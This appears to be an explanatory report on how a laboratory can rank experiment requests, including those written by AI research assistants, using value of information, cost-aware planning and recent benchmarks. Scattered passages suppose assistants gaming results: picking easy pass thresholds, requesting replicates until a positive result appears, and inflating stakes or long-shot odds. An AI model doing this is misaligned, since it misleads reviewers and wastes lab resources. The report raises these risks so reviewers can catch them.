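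A test can also be worth a lot even if it is expected to provide very little information. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that a rare event with severe consequences may deserve attention even when the expected information gain is modest. For example, a company might be about to ship a batch of enzyme that has a 1% chance of containing a toxin. Shipping a toxic batch would cost $1 million, and discarding any batch costs $50,000. Without a test, the company should ship, with an expected loss of $10,000. With a perfect test, it would discard only a toxic batch, and the expected loss would be $500. The test is therefore worth $9,500, although it provides only 0.08 bits of information on average.

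King gives a general formula that covers both approaches, in which the best experiment is the one with the highest expected utility. The user decides whether utility means fewer bits of uncertainty, better predictions, money or some mixture. King himself prefers "expected scientific value" to informativeness alone. He would also count the chance that the experiment fails, along with the costs and hazards that a request should list. If the gel failed one time in five and those failures taught the laboratory nothing, it would be worth $480 before costs, which would rank it below mass spectrometry.

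### Check the stakes first

If the right remedy were worth $200 instead of $2,000, perhaps because a supplier sells the same enzyme for that much, each test would cost more than it is worth. The gel would be worth $60 and cost $100, light scattering would be worth $40 and cost $50, and mass spectrometry would be worth $100 and cost $600. The biochemist should therefore add inhibitors without running any of the tests.

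The information gains haven't changed. The gel still provides 1.00 bit, and light scattering still provides the most information per dollar. Information per dollar can rank tests, but it can't show that the laboratory should run none of them.

The gel's value is 0.3 times that of the right remedy, so it justifies its $100 cost only if that remedy is worth at least $333 ($100 ÷ 0.3). The same calculation gives break-even points of $250 for light scattering and $1,200 for mass spectrometry. The best single test depends on the value of the right remedy, as follows.

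| Worth of the right remedy | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below $250 | No test |
| $250 to $500 | Light scattering |
| $500 to $2,500 | Gel |
| Above $2,500 | Mass spectrometry |

A reviewer should therefore check the claimed stakes first. If the assistant had written $3,000 instead of $2,000, the best request would have been a $600 test instead of a $100 one, and nothing about the chemistry would look wrong. The stakes are also the number the assistant is least likely to know, because they depend on the laboratory's plans and budget. The biochemist can check them by asking what it would cost to replace the enzyme and what the laboratory would do if nobody ever fixed the problem.

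### Where a language model gets its numbers

Besides the stakes, the calculation needs a list of hypotheses, a probability for each, and the probability of each result under each hypothesis. When the requester is a language model, the easiest way to get these is to ask the model. Choudhury and colleagues found that, by default, models put far too much probability on a few hypotheses. Even GPT-4o, one of the better models they tested, often suggested hypotheses that earlier results had ruled out.

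A second way is to simulate the experiment under each hypothesis. The simulator can be a physical model or a language model that predicts results. King advises running it over the whole range of uncertain inputs, so that it gives a range of possible outcomes rather than a single number that looks more exact than it is.

A third way is to let the language model supply the hypotheses and have a separate statistical procedure do the arithmetic. BED-LLM, the method that Choudhury and colleagues developed, works like this. It goes through five steps at each turn:

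1. The model lists many hypotheses, and the program discards any that contradict what is already known. The survivors all get the same probability.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question and each hypothesis, the model estimates the probability of every possible answer.
4. The program calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best one.
5. The program adds the answer to the record, and the cycle starts again.

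In the enzyme example, each question would be a test. If enzyme frozen straight after purification is still active, the first step would be to rule out any cause that would have destroyed it during purification.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions, a game in which a player asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden target. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates on 100 targets per category.

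| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model picks the most informative of the candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM calculates the information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without discarding contradicted hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The second and third rows use the same procedure for generating hypotheses and questions, so the difference between them comes from calculating the value of an experiment instead of asking the model to judge it. The last row shows that the calculation is useless if its inputs are bad. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models may judge better without the calculation.

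BED-LLM is slow because it repeats the whole calculation at every turn. Hartmann and colleagues instead trained a model to ask good questions by rewarding it for both information gain and correct guesses. This more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, while using less than a twenty-fifth of the computation needed to run BED-LLM. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 4.2 and 1.8 percentage points.

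In both methods, the model that asks the questions also supplies the probabilities, so its blind spots carry over into the score. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, gave these roles to separate models. They fixed a list of 200 animals in advance, had a larger model, GPT-5, estimate the answers, and trained a smaller model to reason about what to ask. The trained model beat both earlier methods in most categories and took 39 seconds per game, compared with 40 minutes for BED-LLM. With this smaller model, BED-LLM did only slightly better than letting the model reason for itself.

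Kriz and colleagues also tried the approach on simulated medical consultations. After the model was trained on guessing games about diseases, its questions led to the right answer in 94.7% of dermatology cases, up from 90.5%, and 90.2% of cases from other specialties, up from 84.8%. Each group had fewer than 100 cases, so chance could account for gains of that size.

These studies were done in settings very different from a wet lab. In Twenty Questions, every question has the same cost, and the answer comes at once from a model that has been given the target. The methods also measure value in bits of information, so a laboratory using one would still have to add its own costs and stakes. *From Answers to Policies* gives a formula for information minus cost, but the system it describes doesn't calculate it and relies on the model's judgement instead.

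In a field with plenty of data, an ordinary statistical model can supply the probabilities without a language model. King describes BATCHIE, which chooses which drug combinations to test based on how much each test should improve its model of how cells respond. In a screen of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments had been run.

### When the true cause is not on the list

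All of these calculations assume that one of the listed hypotheses is true. In *value of information four examples*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a graduate student in operations research calls this the "small world" assumption, meaning that the model is complete and unbiased. In some problems, the student adds, listing the options is harder than choosing between them, and research problems are often of this kind.

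Kriz and colleagues showed the damage by training one model with a list of 100 mammals and another with a list of 100 animals of all kinds, then asking both to guess animals. With only mammals on the list, the question "Is it a mammal?" gives no information, because the answer is always yes. The model trained on mammals did worse on other animals than a model with no such training, and it did worse even on mammals than the model trained on the wider list.

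The same mistake can happen in a laboratory. If the assistant had listed only three proteases as possible explanations, the gel would have an expected information gain of zero, because each protease would produce fragments. Yet a gel without fragments would show that all three explanations were wrong.

One reply is to add "something else" to the list. If it has a probability of 0.1, the other probabilities shrink in proportion, and none of the three remedies would fix it, the net values fall to $440 for the gel, $310 for light scattering and $300 for mass spectrometry. The gel still has the highest value, but the probability of oxidation after a negative gel would be 0.49 instead of 0.6.

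One weakness of this repair is that "something else" implies no particular result, so somebody has to guess what each test would show if it were true. The repair also ignores how the laboratory would find out that the cause was something else. A negative gel would look the same whether the cause was oxidation or something nobody had thought of. Mass spectrometry might show that none of the three causes fits, but the calculation leaves out that benefit unless somebody assigns it a value.

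The other replies are more habits than formulas. King recommends treating a large mismatch between prediction and result as a reason to look for new explanations, and warns that a model with a missing mechanism may otherwise fit the data by distorting its other parameters. A laboratory can also have a person or a different model write a second list before anyone sees the first. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* suggests that research facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work. Such experiments tend to score badly on any calculation that relies on those assumptions.

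### When the probabilities are made up

In the enzyme example, the assistant estimated the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after reading some notes, without any measurements, and the results depend heavily on them. The next table gives the net value of each test under three sets of probabilities, listed in the order protease, oxidation, clumping.

| Probabilities | Gel | Light scattering | Mass spectrometry |
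|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | $500 | $350 | $400 |
| One third each | $567 | $617 | $733 |
| 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | $20 | $30 | −$400 |

The best option differs in each row. The second row follows from BED-LLM's rule of equal probabilities. The third is the kind of estimate to expect from an overconfident model, and it makes the value of every test close to zero or negative.

This is a serious objection to trusting a single figure, but the reviewer can decide without exact probabilities. The gel and light scattering are both better than no test in all three rows, whereas mass spectrometry loses $400 in one. The laboratory could approve either cheap test based on rough numbers and ask for better evidence before spending $600.

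It also helps to ask how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. As long as a protease is the most likely explanation and oxidation the second most likely, the gel is worth $2,000 times the probability of oxidation, so it covers its $100 cost if that probability is above 0.05. A biochemist may be quite sure that it is, even if they can't say whether it is 0.2 or 0.4.

Someone who approves a $100 gel on instinct, without estimating its value in numbers, is still betting that it will save more than $100, but nobody else can check the bet. If the probabilities are written down, others can compare them with the laboratory's records of past failures, and later with the outcome. Whether current models' forecasts deserve any trust has to be measured, as a later section discusses.

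### When there is no decision to improve

Much basic research does not lead to a remedy. A biologist who asks how an enzyme folds may have no action in mind that depends on the answer, so there seems to be no value of information to measure.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* offers a way round this by treating what to claim, and whether to stop and claim it, as the decision. Suppose a scientist has to publish a probability for each hypothesis and is later scored by log₂ of the probability they gave to the true one. A probability of 0.5 earns −1, a probability of 0.2 earns −2.32, and a probability of 1 earns the maximum score of 0. The scientist does best on average by publishing the probabilities they believe.

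For the enzyme, the expected score is −1.49 before any test and −0.49 after the gel. This improvement of 1.00 equals the gel's expected information gain in bits. Expected information gain is therefore the value of information for someone whose only decision is what to publish and whose reward is this logarithmic score.

That makes bits a reasonable measure for basic research, but they still have to be weighed against dollars. The formula in *From Answers to Policies* does this with a user-chosen factor that converts cost into information. If the laboratory would pay less than $69 for a bit, none of the three tests is worth running. It should choose light scattering between $69 and $180, the gel between $180 and about $1,030, and mass spectrometry above that. The choice therefore still depends on the stakes, now expressed as a price per bit, and the reviewer should question that price just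 as closely.

The price per bit also can't be the same for every question, because the formula counts one bit about which brand of tube an enzyme sticks to as much as one bit about whether a drug is toxic. King thinks an AI system can estimate how far answering a question would reduce uncertainty or open up further experiments, but not which human needs should come first. People would have to set the price, and they may reasonably set it high for a question whose answer has no known use yet.

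## How should requests be ranked when money, time and bench space are limited?

The gel has the highest net value of any single test in the enzyme example, but the biochemist can run more than one. If the gel shows no fragments, light scattering can still distinguish oxidation from clumping. The laboratory should therefore compare whole plans, in which each next step depends on the result before it. It also has to consider other requests that need the same money, technicians and machines.

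### The cheapest plan

King gives a formula for the plan that identifies the true hypothesis at the lowest average cost. Let b be the current list of hypotheses with their probabilities, and M(b) the lowest average cost of finding out which one is true:

M(b) = min over e of [c(e) + Σ P(o) × M(b_o)]

Here e is an experiment, c(e) is its cost, P(o) is the probability of outcome o, and b_o is the updated list after that outcome. M is zero once there is nothing left to distinguish. The formula is recursive because M appears on both sides, so we solve it by starting from the end.

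If only oxidation and clumping remain, light scattering distinguishes them for $50. If only the protease and oxidation remain, the gel distinguishes them for $100. Starting with the gel costs $100, plus $50 in the half of cases where it is negative, for an average of $125. Starting with light scattering costs $50, plus $100 in the 80% of cases without clumps, for an average of $130.

Every plan in the next table identifies the cause. Identifying it is worth $1,000, so each plan's net value is $1,000 minus the plan's cost. Each test takes a day.

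| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Net value before delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gel, then light scattering if needed | $125 | 1.5 days | $875 |
| Light scattering, then gel if needed | $130 | 1.8 days | $870 |
| Gel and light scattering together | $150 | 1 day | $850 |
| Mass spectrometry | $600 | 1 day | $400 |

All three plans that combine the two cheap tests net far more than the best single test, which nets $500. Mass spectrometry is the best single test when the right remedy is worth more than $2,500, but combining the cheap tests is better whatever the remedy is worth, because together they give the same answer for at most $150.

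King's formula assumes that finding the cause is worth the money. The laboratory can drop that assumption by adding the option, at every step, to stop testing and use the most promising remedy. Starting with the gel is then worthwhile only if the right remedy is worth more than $250. If it is worth less, the biochemist should add inhibitors without testing first.

### One after another, or all at once

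Running the tests in sequence saves $25 but takes half a day longer, on average. It saves money because half the time the laboratory never needs light scattering. Running both at once is better if a day's delay costs more than $50, as it might if a technician has nothing else to do until the enzyme works.

The cost of the light-scattering run should include both its $50 price and what other people lose while the machine is busy. If another group would have got $200 of value from the slot, booking both tests at once is justified only if a day's delay would cost more than $250. King includes this opportunity cost among the things a selection rule should count, along with the possibility of running experiments in parallel and the value of confirming an important result quickly.

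### Shortcuts and what they give up

A person can solve the recursion on paper for three tests. Ten yes-or-no tests can be run in 3.6 million orders, and there are even more possible plans because the next test can depend on the earlier results. King cites a 1976 proof by Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest that finding the cheapest plan is intractable in general, meaning no known method is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time on large problems.

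The usual shortcut is a greedy rule, which picks the test that looks best on its own, runs it, and then repeats the process. For the enzyme, a greedy rule based on net value picks the gel and then light scattering, which is the best plan. A greedy rule based on information per dollar starts with light scattering and wastes $5.

Greedy rules do worse when tests are valuable mainly in combination. Suppose the right remedy were worth $300 and light scattering cost $70. The gel and light scattering would each lose $10 on average if run alone, so a greedy rule based on net value would run neither. Yet running the gel first, then light scattering if needed, would gain $15. Looking two steps ahead would find this plan but miss one that became worthwhile only at the third step.

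A cleverer shortcut is to estimate how much testing will remain. In *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*, Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues built this into the software behind an early robot scientist, which multiplies the number of further tests it expects to need by the average cost of the other tests, then adds the cost of the test being considered. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, explain that the expected number of tests comes from coding theory. Singling out a hypothesis with probability p should take about −log₂ p yes-or-no tests, rounded up.

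After a negative gel, oxidation has probability 0.6 and would need one more test, while clumping has probability 0.4 and would need two. That averages 1.4 more tests at $50 each. The gel is negative in half of all cases, so these tests add $35 to the estimated cost of starting with the gel, for a total of $135. The estimate for starting with light scattering is $160. Mass spectrometry is left out because the method is designed for yes-or-no results. Both estimates are too high, since the true costs are $125 and $130, but they still lead to the right choice, the gel.

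### When the laboratory will use only one option

The three tests all address the same question, but requests are often about separate candidates, such as different ways of making an enzyme last longer in storage, and the laboratory will adopt only the best. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order for testing such options. He described them as closed boxes that Pandora pays to open one at a time, keeping only the best prize.

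Each option gets an index, which depends only on that option. Suppose testing it costs c and gives a reward R with probability p, and otherwise nothing. If the laboratory already had something worth z, the test would bring an average improvement of p × (R − z). The index is the value of z at which this improvement exactly equals the cost:

z = R − c/p

The laboratory should test the option with the highest index first, and stop once the best result so far is worth more than every remaining index.

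Suppose option A is a new storage buffer and option B is a redesigned version of the enzyme.

| Option | Cost of test | Chance of success | Reward | Net value alone | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 50% | $1,000 | $400 | 800 |
| B | $100 | 20% | $2,000 | $300 | 1,500 |

The laboratory should test B first, even though A looks better by itself. It then needs to test A only if B fails. This plan yields $620 on average. Testing A first yields only $600, because B would be worth testing whether or not A worked. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same explanation for a similar example.

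Testing B first therefore gains $20, because one time in five it saves the cost of testing A. In Weitzman's own example, with two manufacturing technologies, the better order was worth 56.3 and the worse one 55.9. The wrong order may therefore reduce the value only slightly, so reviewers who can't estimate the indexes precisely needn't worry much.

Weitzman argues that risky options with a large possible reward should often come early, since success ends the search. If every option has the same reward, the rule simplifies to first testing the one with the highest chance of success per dollar. This suits a lab that needs to replace a discontinued reagent when any substitute that works would be equally good.

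### Where Weitzman's rule fails

The rule works only if the laboratory can keep testing after the first test. If there is money for only one test, A is the right choice. Weitzman warns that when the laboratory can test only some of the options, the rule gives the best order for those selected but can't be used to select them. A firm deadline causes much the same problem.

It also requires the options to be independent. If A and B both depend on the enzyme tolerating salt, A's failure makes B less likely to work. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, the laboratory should start with an option whose result gives information about the others, but he saw no simple rule for most such cases.

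One practical method for related options is Bayesian optimisation, which King describes as the most widely used approach in self-driving laboratories. A statistical model predicts the result for each untested condition and estimates the uncertainty, and a scoring rule balances conditions predicted to do well against conditions whose predictions are uncertain. King distinguishes this from active learning, which aims to improve the model instead of finding the best condition. A laboratory that wants to know why the enzyme fails in salt should not rank its requests by which buffer is likely to work best.

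Weitzman also assumed that nobody adopts an option without testing it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped this assumption and found that the best order of tests and the best point to stop can both change. If a buffer that doesn't work does no harm, the laboratory could adopt A without testing it after B fails. That would save $100 in 80% of cases and raise the value of the plan from $620 to $700.

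Other exceptions arise when a laboratory runs tests in parallel, may abandon a project halfway, is averse to risk, or collects some benefit before the search ends. For example, a cheap buffer that gives a modest improvement may be worth testing first if the laboratory can use it while looking for something better. Weitzman still expected any good plan to include something like his rule, and he suggested using it as a rough guide for screening projects.

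### The top estimate is usually too high

Estimates of an experiment's value contain errors, so choosing the request with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value has been overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when each estimate would be right on average.

Suppose ten requests are each worth $1,000. The estimates of their value are independent and follow a bell curve around $1,000, with a standard error (the typical size of an error) of $500. On average, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by $770. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures, which give this overestimate as a multiple of the standard error.

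| Requests compared | Overestimate, in standard errors | With a $500 standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | $280 |
| 4 | 1.03 | $515 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $770 |

With 100 requests, the overestimate would be about $1,250. An AI research assistant can easily write 100 requests in an afternoon, so the problem gets worse as proposals become easier to write.

If a laboratory chooses the request with the highest estimated value, that estimate will be too high on average, or at best correct. It is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best request, which is correct on average, and the chosen request can't be worth more than the best one.

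Real requests differ in value, which makes the top one easier to identify. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports an average overestimate of 0.54 standard errors, or $270 here. Smith and Winkler had originally reported 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation. The laboratory would choose the best of the three 73% of the time.

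The effect is smaller when all the estimates share the same errors. If one AI research assistant used the same inflated value for a working enzyme in all ten requests, the error would make all ten look too valuable without favouring any one of them, so the laboratory would still need to check the stakes separately.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse inflates the estimate but doesn't make the choice wrong. If the ten estimates are equally reliable, the request with the highest one is still the best choice. The inflation matters when the laboratory compares the estimate with a cost. If each of the ten requests cost $1,500 to carry out, every one would lose $500, but the highest estimate would exceed $1,500 about four times in five.

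### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction moves each estimate towards the average:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the requests' true values. If the true values are all the same, w is 0 and every request gets the average. If the estimates contain no errors, w is 1 and each request keeps its original estimate.

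Suppose the average estimate is $1,000, τ is $250, and two requests stand out.

| Request | Estimate | Standard error | w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1,800 | $500 | 0.20 | $1,160 |
| Y | $1,500 | $200 | 0.61 | $1,305 |

Y overtakes X because Y's estimate is more reliable. The correction can change the ranking as well as the expected value, so it helps to ask for a standard error or a range with each estimate.

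τ is hard to estimate. If the estimates are similarly reliable, the laboratory can estimate τ² by taking the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of all the estimates and subtracting σ². With only ten requests, the result will be rough. Records of what past experiments turned out to be worth would be a better source. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that some bias remains if the assumptions about the true values are wrong. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a more flexible model that can shrink some experiments' estimates more than others.

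Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities for such a correction would come from and offers an alternative that doesn't need them. The laboratory sets a minimum acceptable value and calculates how many standard errors each estimate could fall before it missed the minimum. If the minimum is $1,000, X could fall by 1.6 standard errors and Y by 2.5, so Y again ranks first. This method needs a sensible minimum, and a different minimum can reverse the ranking.

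Shrinking is compatible with Weitzman's advice to try risky options early, because the two deal with different kinds of uncertainty. Option B is risky because nobody knows whether it will work, and the test will settle that. Shrinking corrects for errors in the estimates themselves, here a 20% chance of success and a $2,000 reward. B should still go first unless its real chance of success is below about 8%, or its reward is below $1,300. An assistant that exaggerates long shots could easily be wrong by that much.

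### A test of selection rules with real yeast

In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), Ross King's team compared selection rules in a working laboratory, using a forerunner of Adam. The robot had to rediscover what eight yeast genes do in the known pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids. Each experiment was a growth test like Adam's, with one or two chemicals added to the medium.

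Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* compares three rules for choosing experiments: the cost-aware method that Bryant and colleagues had developed, choosing the cheapest experiment not yet done, and choosing at random. Nine chemicals, used singly or in pairs, gave 45 possible experiments for each gene and 360 in total. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, so the team allowed at most five rounds.

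Using the cost-aware rule cost a third as much as using the cheapest-first rule and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, even with poor equipment. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) reports about 25% noise in the robot's growth readings, mostly because of contamination.

The hundredfold saving over random choice depends heavily on the price list. Relative costs ranged from 10 for the cheapest chemical to 9,375 for phosphoenolpyruvate. Of the 45 possible choices for each gene, nine include phosphoenolpyruvate, so random choice would start with it one time in five. Any rule that avoided this chemical would have saved a great deal. The threefold saving over cheapest-first is better evidence for planning, because cheapest-first also avoids expensive chemicals. Cheapest-first wastes money on experiments that do little to separate the hypotheses.

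The team also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, Craven (2009) quotes the finding that the robot and the best of the nine did not differ significantly in how many rounds they needed to reach a given accuracy. Scientific American reported that the robot spent less than the students, but Sverchkov and Craven describe the costs as comparable. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

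This problem was easy in one important respect, because the pathway was already known and each hypothesis only matched a gene to a reaction. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* has since applied automatic experiment selection to a far larger model of metabolism. Neither study shows that the method would work when nobody can list the possible answers.

### Batches and duplicate requests

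A laboratory that runs several experiments at once should choose them by how much information they give together, rather than just take the top few from a ranked list. Suppose the biochemist could also run a second $100 test that detects proteases as reliably as the gel. Each protease test gives 1.00 bit of information and light scattering gives 0.72, so the two protease tests would rank first and second. Together they would give only 1.00 bit, because the second repeats the first. The gel and light scattering together give 1.49 bits.

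Sverchkov and Craven describe MEED, a method for choosing experiments on gene regulation that avoids the mistake of selecting a batch by individual rank alone. It picks the most informative experiment first, then repeatedly picks the one that adds most to those already chosen. In a simulation, MEED's batches were much more efficient than batches of the individually top-ranked experiments.

The software by Bryant and colleagues deletes duplicate requests, and any experiments that the robot has already run, before it ranks the rest. Two AI research assistants may describe the same experiment in different words, so people should compare the designs, which is much easier when requests have labelled fields.

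A repeat can still be useful if results are unreliable. If each gel is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a second gel raises the value of the information from $440 to $476, but that $36 gain doesn't justify the $100 the gel costs. The laboratory should treat a repeat as a new request and work out what it would add, rather than automatically approving or rejecting it.

### Scarce hours and failed runs

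When one resource runs out before the others, the laboratory should rank requests by value per unit of that resource. Suppose a technician has eight hours free. One request would take all eight and is worth $1,000 after costs. Two others would take four hours each and are worth $600 and $550. Together, the two shorter requests are worth $1,150, which is more than the eight-hour request, even though that request is worth the most by itself.

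Ranking by value per hour can also go wrong, because nobody can run part of an experiment. A three-hour request worth $480 has the highest value per hour, but approving it first would leave room for only one of the four-hour requests, for a total of $1,080. With only a handful of requests, comparing the combinations directly works best.

Failed runs also use up money and time. If the gel fails one time in five and the laboratory repeats it until it works, its average cost rises from $100 to $125. Running the two cheap tests in either order then costs $150 on average, so the gel loses its advantage. If the gel fails more often than that, light scattering should go first, unless delay is expensive. This assumes that the laboratory has enough enzyme to try again. If a failed run would destroy the last sample, the request should include the value of whatever else people could have done with it.

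### When to stop asking

The laboratory should stop testing when no remaining plan is worth its cost. After a negative gel, light scattering would still be worth $800 and cost $50, so the biochemist should continue. If the right remedy were worth only $100, light scattering would be worth $40, less than its $50 cost, so the biochemist should treat the enzyme for oxidation and accept a 40% chance of being wrong. The $100 already spent on the gel does not affect this choice.

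The laboratory should choose its stopping rule before it sees the results. King warns that stopping when a desired result appears can invalidate ordinary statistical tests. If a useless remedy has a 5% chance of seeming to work in any one experiment, a laboratory that runs up to five independent experiments and stops at the first success has a 23% chance of a false success. An AI research assistant that keeps requesting replicates until the result is positive creates the same problem, so the record should include every run.

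A spending limit is a useful safeguard because an assistant whose probability estimates are badly wrong may always find another test that looks worthwhile. The program by Bryant and colleagues stops when it has used up its resources, reached a limit on the number of experiments, or run out of new ones to suggest.

Sometimes the laboratory has to stop without an answer. For five of the eight yeast genes, more than one hypothesis remained because the chemicals needed to distinguish between them weren't available. Another growth experiment with the same nine chemicals would have wasted money, even though the answer was still uncertain. The only request worth considering was for a new chemical or a different kind of test.

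## Can current models tell which experiments are worth running?

Every rule for ranking experiments needs estimates of what an experiment will show and what the result would be worth. An AI research assistant that requests an experiment usually supplies those estimates itself. A laboratory therefore needs to know how well current models forecast results, spot flawed designs and choose between experiments.

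Testing how well a model ranks experiments is expensive, because somebody has to run the ones it ranked last as well as those it ranked first to find out which it was wrong to reject. Most of the evidence therefore comes from machine-learning research, where an experiment may need less than an hour on one computer.

### A study that ran every experiment

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven papers on language processing. The papers first appeared in August and September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for the models to copy. Four of the models were large (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) and two were smaller (GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3).

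For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments and predicted that one statistic in each would pass a stated threshold. It then gave each prediction a probability and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies that drafted, criticised and revised the proposals.

This produced 415 experiments. Either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol attempted each one, regardless of rank, and 412 gave a result. Three models then audited the results. Kanke called an experiment sound if it followed its design and produced valid evidence, valuable if its research value was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and new if a literature search found no close earlier work.

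Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. On average, about three in five of the large models' experiments met this standard, compared with about one in five of the smaller models'. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were much better at this than the other models.

The models therefore had good experiments to choose from, but there is little evidence that they chose well. In 38% of cases, a model's top choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the model had written first did about as well, with the top choice ahead by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

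Models ranked the experiment they had written first at the top 47% of the time. They also tended to write down obvious ideas first. An assistant's ranking may therefore partly reflect the order in which it thought of the experiments, so a laboratory should shuffle the proposals before asking any model to rank them.

These results have some weaknesses. The proposing models knew that all five experiments would run, so they might have ranked them more carefully if the ranking had decided which ones ran. Models supplied all the labels, two of the three auditors were among the models under test, and there was no human comparison. To check the auditors, Kanke had another model plant one defect in each of ten experiments. By majority vote, the auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms about the ten originals.

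### Likely successes and useful experiments

The models' first choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time, and their last choices 29%. Choosing experiments that are likely to pass can conflict with choosing the most informative ones. If an experiment has a 95% chance of passing, finding out whether it passed provides at most 0.29 bits of information, compared with up to 1 bit if the chance is 50%.

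The conflict isn't inevitable. A pass rate of 47% is close to an even chance, so it doesn't show that the first choices were uninformative. The auditors also ranked experiments higher if they had passed, mostly because those experiments gave clearer evidence. The problem arises when an assistant chooses an experiment whose result it already knows over one whose result it can't predict. Reviewers can spot this from the registered probabilities. They should question a top-ranked request if its predicted outcome is nearly certain, unless a surprise would change an important decision, as with the possibly toxic batch of enzyme.

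An assistant can also make success more likely by choosing an easy threshold. In four proposals based on the same paper, models tested whether a system's own errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Kanke's reviewers, also models, read all four results as support for the idea. Three proposals had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

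GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set a stricter test, requiring the statistic to clear the threshold even after allowing for its margin of error. Their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Half of the sound experiments that failed were informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. A laboratory that judged its assistants by how often their experiments passed would reward them for setting easy thresholds.

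### Forecasts of computer experiments

The Brier score, the usual measure for probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In Kanke's study, the models' forecasts of their own experiments scored 0.192, where lower is better. A baseline that gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers scored 0.240, so the forecasts contained information beyond that pass rate.

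However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after seeing only the paper and the five written proposals. The proposing model was ahead by 0.006, with a confidence interval from 0.021 ahead to 0.009 behind. It had also searched the literature and read the code, but this brought no measurable benefit, possibly because each proposal had to be complete enough for a separate executor and so gave the copy most of the relevant information.

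Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a slightly better score of 0.179. So a reviewer can get a forecast at least as good as the assistant's from models that haven't seen the assistant's reasoning. A later section covers how to use such independent judges.

The models also differed in calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low on average, and the other four gave probabilities that were too high, so a laboratory can't apply the same correction to every model.

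Predicting an experiment's exact result is harder than predicting whether it will pass. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. Newer models made smaller errors. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the minimum possible given random variation between runs.

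### Forecasts of wet-lab results

Several benchmarks now test how well AI models forecast the results of laboratory experiments. Some, such as *SciPredict* (2026), mostly question models without giving them any tools. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave AI agents eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but banned them from looking up the results.

Tu and colleagues took 100 tasks from published papers in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and built another 16 from unpublished experiments. In each task, the agent read descriptions of a set of real experiments and had to rank them by their measured outcome. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, each with a different additive, by how much product they gave.

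The 12 models tested included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each ranking was scored by its correlation with the measurements, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random ones average 0. On the published tasks, the average scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. If predictions and measurements both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.478 would mean ordering about two in three pairs correctly.

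The models' rankings are useful for deciding what to try first, but far too unreliable to replace the experiments. Memory of published results can't fully explain the models' scores, because nearly all of them also beat random ranking on the unpublished experiments. The scores may understate how well models would do on ordinary requests, since Tu and colleagues avoided simple trends and chose most of the published tasks partly for their difficulty.

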